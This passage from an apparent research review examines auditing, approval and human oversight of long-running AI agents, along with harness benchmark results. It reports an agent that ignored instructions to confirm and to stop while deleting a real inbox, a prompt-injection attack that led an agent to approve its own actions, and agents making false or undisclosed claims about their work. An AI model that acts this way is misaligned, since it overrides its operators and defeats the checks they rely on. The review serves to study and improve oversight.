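| Under whose authority? | Only if the harness logs approvals | No | Only if the auditor looked up the approval |
| Was the result checked? | Only that a check ran | No | Yes, with the criteria and the verdict |

An audit report from LongHorizon-Harness can show that an order for 40 laptops exists in the purchasing system, but not how it got there, because the auditor has no transcript of the work.

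The second question is harder than it looks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in memory can cause an action without justifying it. A chronological log doesn't identify either, since the model may have received 200 documents before it chose a supplier. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts such logs into graphs that link each tool call to the data it used. PlanFence's links do the same for plans, but only where the application's code has recorded them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the whole chain from source to action.

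Current logs are weakest at recording whether an action was authorized. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that looks for broken rules. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the program couldn't tell an approved payment from an unapproved one. Its general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

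A useful approval record has to include who gave the approval, what it covers, when it was given, and how many times the agent has used it. The use count matters because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can act on the same approval twice. In the laptop purchase, the approval should cover one order of €48,000, and the count should be stored outside the prompt.

Memory systems can also lose information about authority when they merge notes. A note that a trainee suggested a supplier may become a note that the company uses that supplier. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of this effect, known as authority collapse, in which the merged memory keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. It occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

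All four answers are reliable only if nobody has altered the records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) includes the integrity of evidence in its five dimensions of auditability, with others such as the ability to recover actions and to assign responsibility. A common technique is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. According to *Auditable Agents*, checking each action before it runs and keeping tamper-evident records adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so it can't replace receipts from the environment.

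### Hidden history and widened privileges

The United Nations University report describes two ways that ordinary harness features can undermine an audit. The first is compaction. Liu argues that commercial products generally summarise well enough for the agent to keep working, and that the greater risk is to accountability. Someone who asks months later why an agent reached a decision may find only a summary, with no way to tell what it replaced. OpenAI's Responses API, a service for developers, can return the compacted history in an encoded form that people can't read, so an auditor can't even describe what the model retained.

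Liu may be too confident in the summaries. On ConPACT, a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summarisers kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. An agent can keep working coherently after its summary drops a spending limit, and neither the agent nor the user will notice until the agent overspends.

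Liu recommends that institutions keep each summary as an official record, in a format that doesn't depend on the vendor. If the vendor returns only an encoded version, the harness should at least record which model and prompt settings produced it. With a full session log, an auditor can compare the summary with the events it replaced.

Delegation is the other risk, because a sub-agent may end up able to do more than its parent unless the harness spells out the limits on its access. This can happen even if the harness restricts the list of tools, since a tool may log in with its own credentials. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to ask for prices but not to accept offers, and it has a sub-agent collect quotes through an email service. If that service uses the purchasing manager's account, a supplier may reasonably treat the sub-agent's reply as an acceptance. The log would contain the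 sent message, but an auditor could learn whose authority it carried only from the email service's settings.

Liu suggests an explicit list of permissions for each delegated task, separate processes for sub-agents, and a limit on delegation depth, which is five levels in Claude Code. Managed Agents adds the precaution of keeping passwords and access tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. Anthropic explains that an attacker who obtained such tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

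Liu based the report on published research, product documentation and a review of source code. It gives good reasons to take both risks seriously, but it doesn't measure how often either one occurs or how much the remedies help.

### Whether records help people find faults

Better records clearly help a program designed to look for specific faults. Shah and Kathrotia simulated 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a reused approval, an incomplete rollback or a constraint lost in a summary. Their software recorded what crossed each boundary in the harness, such as text entering the context or the memory, and another program traced each failure back to its source.

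| Records available | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% |
| Full records without comparisons of text before and after a summary | 83.3% |

Recording each event took about half a kilobyte and well under a millisecond. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields that would reveal them, so a high score was to be expected. Comparing the last four rows is more useful, because it suggests that the links matter most. No person read any of the records.

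Studies with human readers are few and small. *DiLLS* (2026) tested 12 developers on failed runs of a team of agents. Each had 20 minutes to examine one run with an ordinary log and 20 minutes to examine another with a display that groups events by plan, action and individual operation. They found an average of 2.25 failures with the log and 3.67 with the display, a statistically significant difference. All three readers of a run agreed on 58% of the failures found with the display and 20% of those found with the log. The display helped most with bad plans and skipped actions, which a record of the plan should make easier to spot. All the runs had failed and the developers knew it, so the study doesn't show whether the display would also lead people to see faults in good work.

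*AgentStepper* (2026) gave half of its 12 participants a debugging tool and the other half the raw logs. Participants with the tool identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with the logs. The two groups understood what an agent had done almost equally well, with median scores of 67% and 64%.

The content of a record matters as well as its layout. In one of the bugs, a tool reported that it had changed a file when it hadn't. The raw log contained the success message, but AgentStepper exposed the false report by saving the actual state of the code after each tool call.

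The paper describes the results on both bugs as statistically significant, which seems too strong. For each bug, the comparison was between three successes in five attempts and one in six. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24.

The least encouraging evidence concerns people who use agents but don't build them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

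For the third study, the researchers designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Every participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary one for the other four.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when a participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
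| Confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain amounts to two judgements out of 48. The averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct ones. The new display helped people catch errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one.

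One reason may be that the display repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. Ticks based on receipts or an independent audit might work better, but the study didn't test them. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

People may not read the records closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who describe their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. A complete log is of limited use to someone who reads only a few lines of it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *LEDGER* that a reviewer with a list of events must still work out which ones bear on a particular conclusion.

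Records can also support research on teams. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used event traces from three experiments to identify who introduced each error and who caught it. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved two or more participants, human or AI. This kind of accountability would be impossible without the traces, but the study had no comparison team that worked without them.

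The literature offers more arguments for auditability than measurements of it. The user studies asked people to debug a program or judge an answer, which tests whether they can tell what happened and whether the result was right. None tested whether a reader could find a missing approval or a plan based on an outdated requirement. A direct test would give auditors the same runs with different records, plant such faults in some of them, and measure the faults found and the false alarms. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records for developers and regulators, but leaves how auditors and regulators would use them to future research.

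## Approval, questions and interruption by the human operator

The operator can step in while the agent is still working and stop the payment if the laptop order contains a mistake, which an auditor who finds the mistake six months later can't do. But every intervention takes the operator's attention.

### Five ways into the plan

Suppose the agent takes 60 actions over 40 minutes to buy the 40 laptops. The operator can intervene at five points in the plan. The times in the table are assumed.

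| Point of entry | What the operator does | Attention | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Reads the four steps and adds a three-year warranty | 5 minutes | A plan for the wrong purchase | A later change, such as a new price |
| Answering a question | Tells the agent which cost centre to charge | 1 minute, plus the break in other work | A wrong guess about a missing detail | A guess that the agent doesn't recognise as one |
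| Approving an action | Checks the order before the agent sends it | 1 minute | An order for 400 laptops | A problem that the prompt doesn't show, such as an expired quote |
| Interrupting | Watches the run and stops the agent when it writes to the wrong supplier | Up to 40 minutes | A mistake that no rule anticipated | A mistake made while the operator looks away |
| Accepting the result | Compares the confirmed order with the request | 5 minutes | The wrong model, while the company can still cancel | Harm that nobody can undo |

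The operator spends 12 minutes supervising the agent if they don't watch it constantly. Approving all 60 actions at 15 seconds each would take 15 minutes and interrupt the operator throughout the 40 minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes another form of control, in which the developer sets the agent's limits before handing over any work.

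Interrupting an agent works only if the harness enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Planning and working together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype discussed in the last section, offers all five points of entry. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Magentic-UI* and test it with models from 2024 and early 2025.

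A lead agent, the orchestrator, first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry out the step. The user can edit the steps directly, comment on them or ask for a new plan. The agents start carrying out the plan only after the user accepts it.

During the work, the orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If it proposes a new plan, it asks the user to approve it. The user can also pause the run, take over the browser and hand it back. The harness treats the user as a member of the agent team, so the orchestrator can assign the user a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. LongHorizon-Harness gives its manager a similar option to ask the user.

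A guard checks each action before it runs. Developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, while scrolling never does. A click may or may not be reversible, so a language model judges whether to ask the operator for approval.

After a task, a model can turn the record of the run, including the user's corrections, into a saved plan. The user can edit the plan, run it again or attach it to a similar request. A company that buys laptops every month would then do most of the planning only once, although Mozannar and colleagues did not test saved plans with users.

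### Simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of a user's help on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, reading files and sometimes writing code. A second language model, without tools, simulated the user. It commented on plans, answered questions, and supplied a final answer if Magentic-UI produced none. One version of this simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents, while another ran on the same model as the agents but had notes on each task, including a solution plan written by a person.

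| Set-up | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a user on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could help a great deal. But the agent's questions during the work can't explain most of the gain. The user with notes raised the number of solved tasks by about 35, while the agent asked for help in only about 16 tasks. At least 19 of the extra successes must therefore have come from comments on the plan, final answers from the user, or chance.

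This user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the notes often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the user to guide the agent indirectly, so it revealed the answer in only 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself. That instruction doesn't address the tasks that the user answered. Part of the 51.9% may therefore reflect the user's knowledge rather than the agent's ability to complete tasks with help.

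Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of feedback because a real person can step in at any time. But that person can also skim the plan, misunderstand the question or be away when it arrives.

### Real users

In the study with real users, 12 people each spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. They gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

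Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. Some of the changes they made during the work had no effect. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after requesting a change to it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the results of these sessions. For the aquarium task, 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it.

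An action guard doesn't help with this kind of error, because looking up a price is harmless. The agent needed to ask about the missing price or at least say that it had used an estimate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a later design that prompts the agent to do this. The harness has the agent review ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and the agent must ask the user about any unresolved choice that matters. If the agent has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, it also reviews the result before reporting back. The agent does these reviews itself, so it can still miss an assumption that it overlooked while working.

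Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, such as web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded against the default settings. With the protections off, one attack made the agent log into Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions. Requiring human approval therefore protects the user only if the agent can't give that approval itself.

### What experienced users do

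Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how approval habits change as people use Claude Code more, based on records from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

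Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more reserved and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

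Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Users who no longer approve each action also have fewer other chances to object.

Claude often ends a turn with a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

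| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
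| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Most of the others brought the person into decisions about the work itself.

These records show how often people intervened, but not whether they did so at the right times. A user who interrupts nine turns out of 100 might have stopped every turn that contained a serious error, or only nine of 30 such turns. To tell which, someone would have to find the errors independently, including those in turns that nobody stopped. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself sorted the reasons in the table, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

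A person also has to know enough to intervene well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions by apparent novices in the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so a session with good checks could score higher on both. The study did not measure whether anyone later used the work.

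### A plan is not permission

In the design Sharma and Shah (2026) describe in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an operator who accepts a plan to buy laptops has not yet approved every step in it. "A plan is not authorization to execute", they write. The plan lists steps, dependencies, checkpoints and what to do after a failure. It becomes executable only after the system has attached the necessary decisions on policy, authority, trust and confidence.

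Authority has a source, a scope and an expiry date, and its owner can revoke it. A policy check can allow a step, forbid it, modify it or require a person's approval. Each plan has a version number. The system executes the approved version and keeps a separate record of the actions it takes.

Sharma and Shah write that a change after authorisation may require a new policy check, but they do not list the changes that require one. Their rules suggest the following for the laptop purchase.

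| What changes | What needs renewing |
|---|---|
| The agent contacts the same suppliers in a different order | Nothing, unless a policy fixes the order |
| The price rises from €48,000 to €52,000 | Finance's approval, which covered only €48,000 |
| The agent chooses another supplier | The policy check on the supplier, and finance's approval if it named the first one |
| The approval expires before the agent orders | The approval, although the plan is the same |
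| A sub-agent will place the order | A delegation no wider than the first agent's own authority |

Magentic-UI shows why the user's approval of a plan isn't enough. Its agents can change course within a step without returning to the orchestrator, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw them do more than the step described. The user had approved only a sentence, which left many actions open. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) instead tie approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes.

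Sharma and Shah present their architecture as a proposal and report no benchmark results. There is also little practical experience with agents that have real authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys 22 systems for running online services. Fourteen only advised a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two had been through a controlled trial in live operation.

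### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval at every step lets the operator catch actions that depart from the plan, but people stop reading the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users reported reading them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do (some reports involved both).

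Resilient Cyber's newsletter *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were sound. A better test is to include requests that reviewers should refuse and see whether they do.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

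| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

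Volunteers who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Each session had only 12 decisions, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation, and the volunteers lacked the facts to judge the requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Stating a request's consequence may work better than showing the full log, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

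When unsafe requests are rare, most of the extra actions that better prompts block are safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Moving from the short description to the stated consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more safe ones and raise the time spent on decisions from 4.5 hours to 9.2. People who see only one unsafe request in 100 prompts would probably also be less alert than these volunteers.

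The obvious remedy is to ask the operator for approval less often. Yan compared two ways of doing this with approval of every action, in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

| Method | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
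| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules decide | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

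Yan's result doesn't settle how much fatigue matters, because a session of about 11 minutes can't show habits that form over months. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

Products are moving towards having a model do the first review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor uses a small model to judge actions that its fixed rules and sandbox don't cover. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains why to the agent, which can then try a safer way. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the model lets through, so these figures don't show that the work is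 safer.

If an agent is allowed to look for another way after a refusal, it may misread what the operator meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that a person may object to the purpose of an action and not just to the method. If the operator refuses a laptop order because the price is too high, the agent can reasonably look for a cheaper quote. If the company has frozen spending, the agent should not look for another supplier. When the operator only clicks "deny", the agent can't tell which reason applies.

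## The same model in different coding harnesses

An operator who is unhappy with a coding agent can change either the model or the harness. The two choices appear to matter about equally on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harness for one model, and a gap of 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness.

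As in the Battleship experiment, finding out how much of such a gap comes from planning requires separating the parts of the harness.

### Where the sixfold claim comes from

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) opens by claiming that changing the harness around a fixed model can produce a sixfold performance gap on the same benchmark. It cites *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026), which gave agents 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The table shows the share of tasks completed by the four models that *SWE-Bench Mobile* compares across harnesses.

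| Model | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 0% | – | 6% |

The sixfold gap comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which completed six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode. One more success in OpenCode would have halved the ratio. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap for GLM-4.6 was 1.5-fold, and GPT-5.1 did best in OpenCode, where Opus did worst.

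The scoring is also unusual because Tian and colleagues check the text of the agent's changes without compiling or running the app. The most common failure was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets the company introduce a feature gradually. Using feature flags is a convention of commercial app development and has little to do with planning.

Low success rates also inflate ratios. In Lee and colleagues' own table for Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 scores between 58.0% and 81.8% in ten harnesses. That 24-point gap is more than twice the gap behind the sixfold claim, but the ratio is only 1.4. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 ranges from 13.9% to 37.6%, a ratio of 2.7. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce Opus 4.6's score of 81.8% using the published code for that harness.

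### Two harnesses, ten models and three kinds of work

Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between Mini-SWE-Agent, the minimal harness from the first section, and OpenCode, a full product. They used five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, all without extended reasoning, on samples from three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs reported faults in existing software (300 tasks);
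- ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves (70 tasks);
- GitTaskBench, where it uses existing code to complete a practical job (54 tasks).

On fault repair, the lead of the larger harness, OpenCode, shrank as the Qwen models improved, from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode hardly helped the old R1 model, helped the middle models more, and led by only two tasks out of 300 with V4-Pro (34.3% to 33.7%). Even the 6-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two harnesses' results are treated as independent samples. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise because both harnesses had the same tasks, but the Qwen trend is suggestive at best.

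The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode, and on GitTaskBench the advantage appeared from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onwards. Hu and colleagues suggest that fault repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained their models to follow, while capable models can make more use of the harness's extra features in open-ended work. This complicates the idea that harnesses simply compensate for weak models. However, *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, finds that weaker models tend to gain more. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% without a harness to 42.5% in its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60% to 68%.

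The larger harness, OpenCode, also affected prompt token use differently depending on the model. On fault repair, Qwen3.7-Max processed about twice as many prompt tokens in OpenCode as in Mini-SWE-Agent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 37% fewer in OpenCode.

### How much the plan contributed

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness to find out which parts of a harness matter. It adds five kinds of component to Mini-SWE-Agent, which they can switch on separately. They tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family.

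The planning component is a to-do list of up to ten items. The model writes and updates it, and only one item can be in progress at a time. The harness checks the format, puts the current list back into the prompt, and reminds the model if it has not updated the list for several rounds.

The other components are four tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files; context compression; written guides, called skills, that the model loads when needed; and two sets of sub-agents. The general sub-agents correspond to stages of software development, such as requirements analysis and code generation. The task-specific ones study the original program's behaviour, compare it with the new program's behaviour, and review the work before submission.

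| Added to Mini-SWE-Agent | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompt tokens, Qwen | Prompt tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain | +21% | +4% |
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific sub-agents | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7% | −10% |
| General sub-agents | Loss | Loss | +10% | +52% |
| Skills | Small gain | Larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54% | −77% |
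| Everything | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16% | +7% |

Explicit planning contributed little. It also barely changed what the agents did. The average numbers of steps and tool calls changed by less than 2% for either model. The models had no extended reasoning, which should have left more room for an external plan to help.

But this was a weak form of externalised planning because no outside check confirmed that an item was done, as with the plan files and ledgers in earlier sections. The result is good evidence against expecting much from a to-do list alone, but it does not show what a task record with independent checks would add.

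Sub-agents had a large effect on the score, but whether they raised or lowered it depended on their instructions. General sub-agents lowered the score and, with DeepSeek, increased token use by half. Task-specific ones gave the largest gain of any component. Two of their three jobs are forms of checking, and all three suit a benchmark in which the agent has to copy an existing program. The gain may therefore come from telling the agent how to test its work rather than from dividing the work among several contexts. Hu and colleagues did not run the natural comparison, a single agent with the same instructions.

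Compression saved the most tokens but also caused the most measured harm. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent still needed. The runs also became shorter, from 142 steps to 54 with DeepSeek, so the agents may have stopped before the program was complete.

Better checking changed how the agents explored the original program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent in Mini-SWE-Agent ran 133 experiments on the original, but its version passed only 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, the agent ran 43 experiments and its version passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the agent in Mini-SWE-Agent ran only three experiments and its version passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 experiments and 75% in NanoHarness.

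The complete NanoHarness recovered about four fifths of Claude Code's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent. If the effects of file tools and task-specific sub-agents were independent, those two components alone would add 10.5 points for Qwen, more than the whole system added, so the gains overlap. The complete version also includes the two components that were harmful on their own. Leaving them out might have produced a better harness, or the other components may have offset the harm.

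### Letting an agent edit the harness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had a language model do the work of a harness engineer. They started with a harness whose only tool was a command line. In each round, one agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice, a second analysed the runs, and a third edited the harness. All three agents used GPT-5.4.

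The editing agent could change the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, sub-agents, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the agent's steps. It could not change the scoring program or the model's settings. It had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The system tested these predictions in the next round and reverted edits that had not worked.

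After ten rounds, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Lin and colleagues then put individual parts of the final harness into the original one to find where the gain came from.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
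| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory holds 12 lessons from earlier runs, the new command-line tool shows relevant requirements from nearby files, and the middleware forces a final check before the agent can finish. None of these parts is a planner. General working rules in the system prompt made performance slightly worse. On hard tasks, memory alone did better than the complete harness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several parts all prompting the agent to recheck its work, which used up turns.

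The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of the fixes it predicted happened, five times the rate for random guesses. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks its edits broke.

The finished harness also raised other models' success rates on the same 89 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had shaped it. The gains were 5.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 10.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The improvement in success hardly carried over to other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the editing, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, with 12% fewer tokens.

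In a similar search by Lee and colleagues, the first six changes on Terminal-Bench 2 all lowered the score. Most altered the prompt or the rules for finishing a task. The seventh, which became the best in that run, gave the agent a summary of the installed software and available files before it started.

### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. The paper divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changing conditions, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the failures are). pass^k measures only consistency.

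*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RiseHarness, a system that improves a harness automatically. It starts by finding tasks that the same model and harness sometimes complete and sometimes fail. A successful run shows that the agent can do the task, so comparing it with a failed run may reveal a problem that the harness could prevent.

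The system records the agent's actions and the harness's internal workings. It uses each pair of runs to work out what the harness should have done differently, and checks whether the harness already did it. It groups similar findings, studies how other harnesses handle the problem, and writes a change. It keeps the change only if the average success rate rises in a full set of repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues improved the Terminus-2 harness separately for GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of 100 difficult command-line tasks. All four changes for DeepSeek concern the evidence the agent needs before it can declare a task complete. The changes for GPT-6 Sol help it recover a broken session, show it what has changed in its files, and give it more information when it is about to finish. The table shows results from four runs of each task.

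| Model and harness | Average success | Tasks solved in all four runs (pass^4) | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, original | 50.3% | 39% | 59% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol, improved | 55.5% | 46% | 60% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, original | 56.8% | 37% | 71% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved | 64.0% | 51% | 73% | 22% |

In the original harness, DeepSeek had the higher average, but GPT-6 Sol had slightly more tasks that it solved on every attempt, so which model is better depends on the measure the operator cares about. The improved harness raised the number of tasks DeepSeek solved on every attempt from 37 to 51, but added only two to the number it solved at least once. The harness mainly made DeepSeek more reliable on tasks it could already solve, as a completion check should.

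DeepSeek's gain in pass^4 is about two standard errors and GPT-6 Sol's is about one, if the two sets of runs are treated as separate samples. The runs that measured these gains may also have been used to choose the version, so tests on other tasks matter more.

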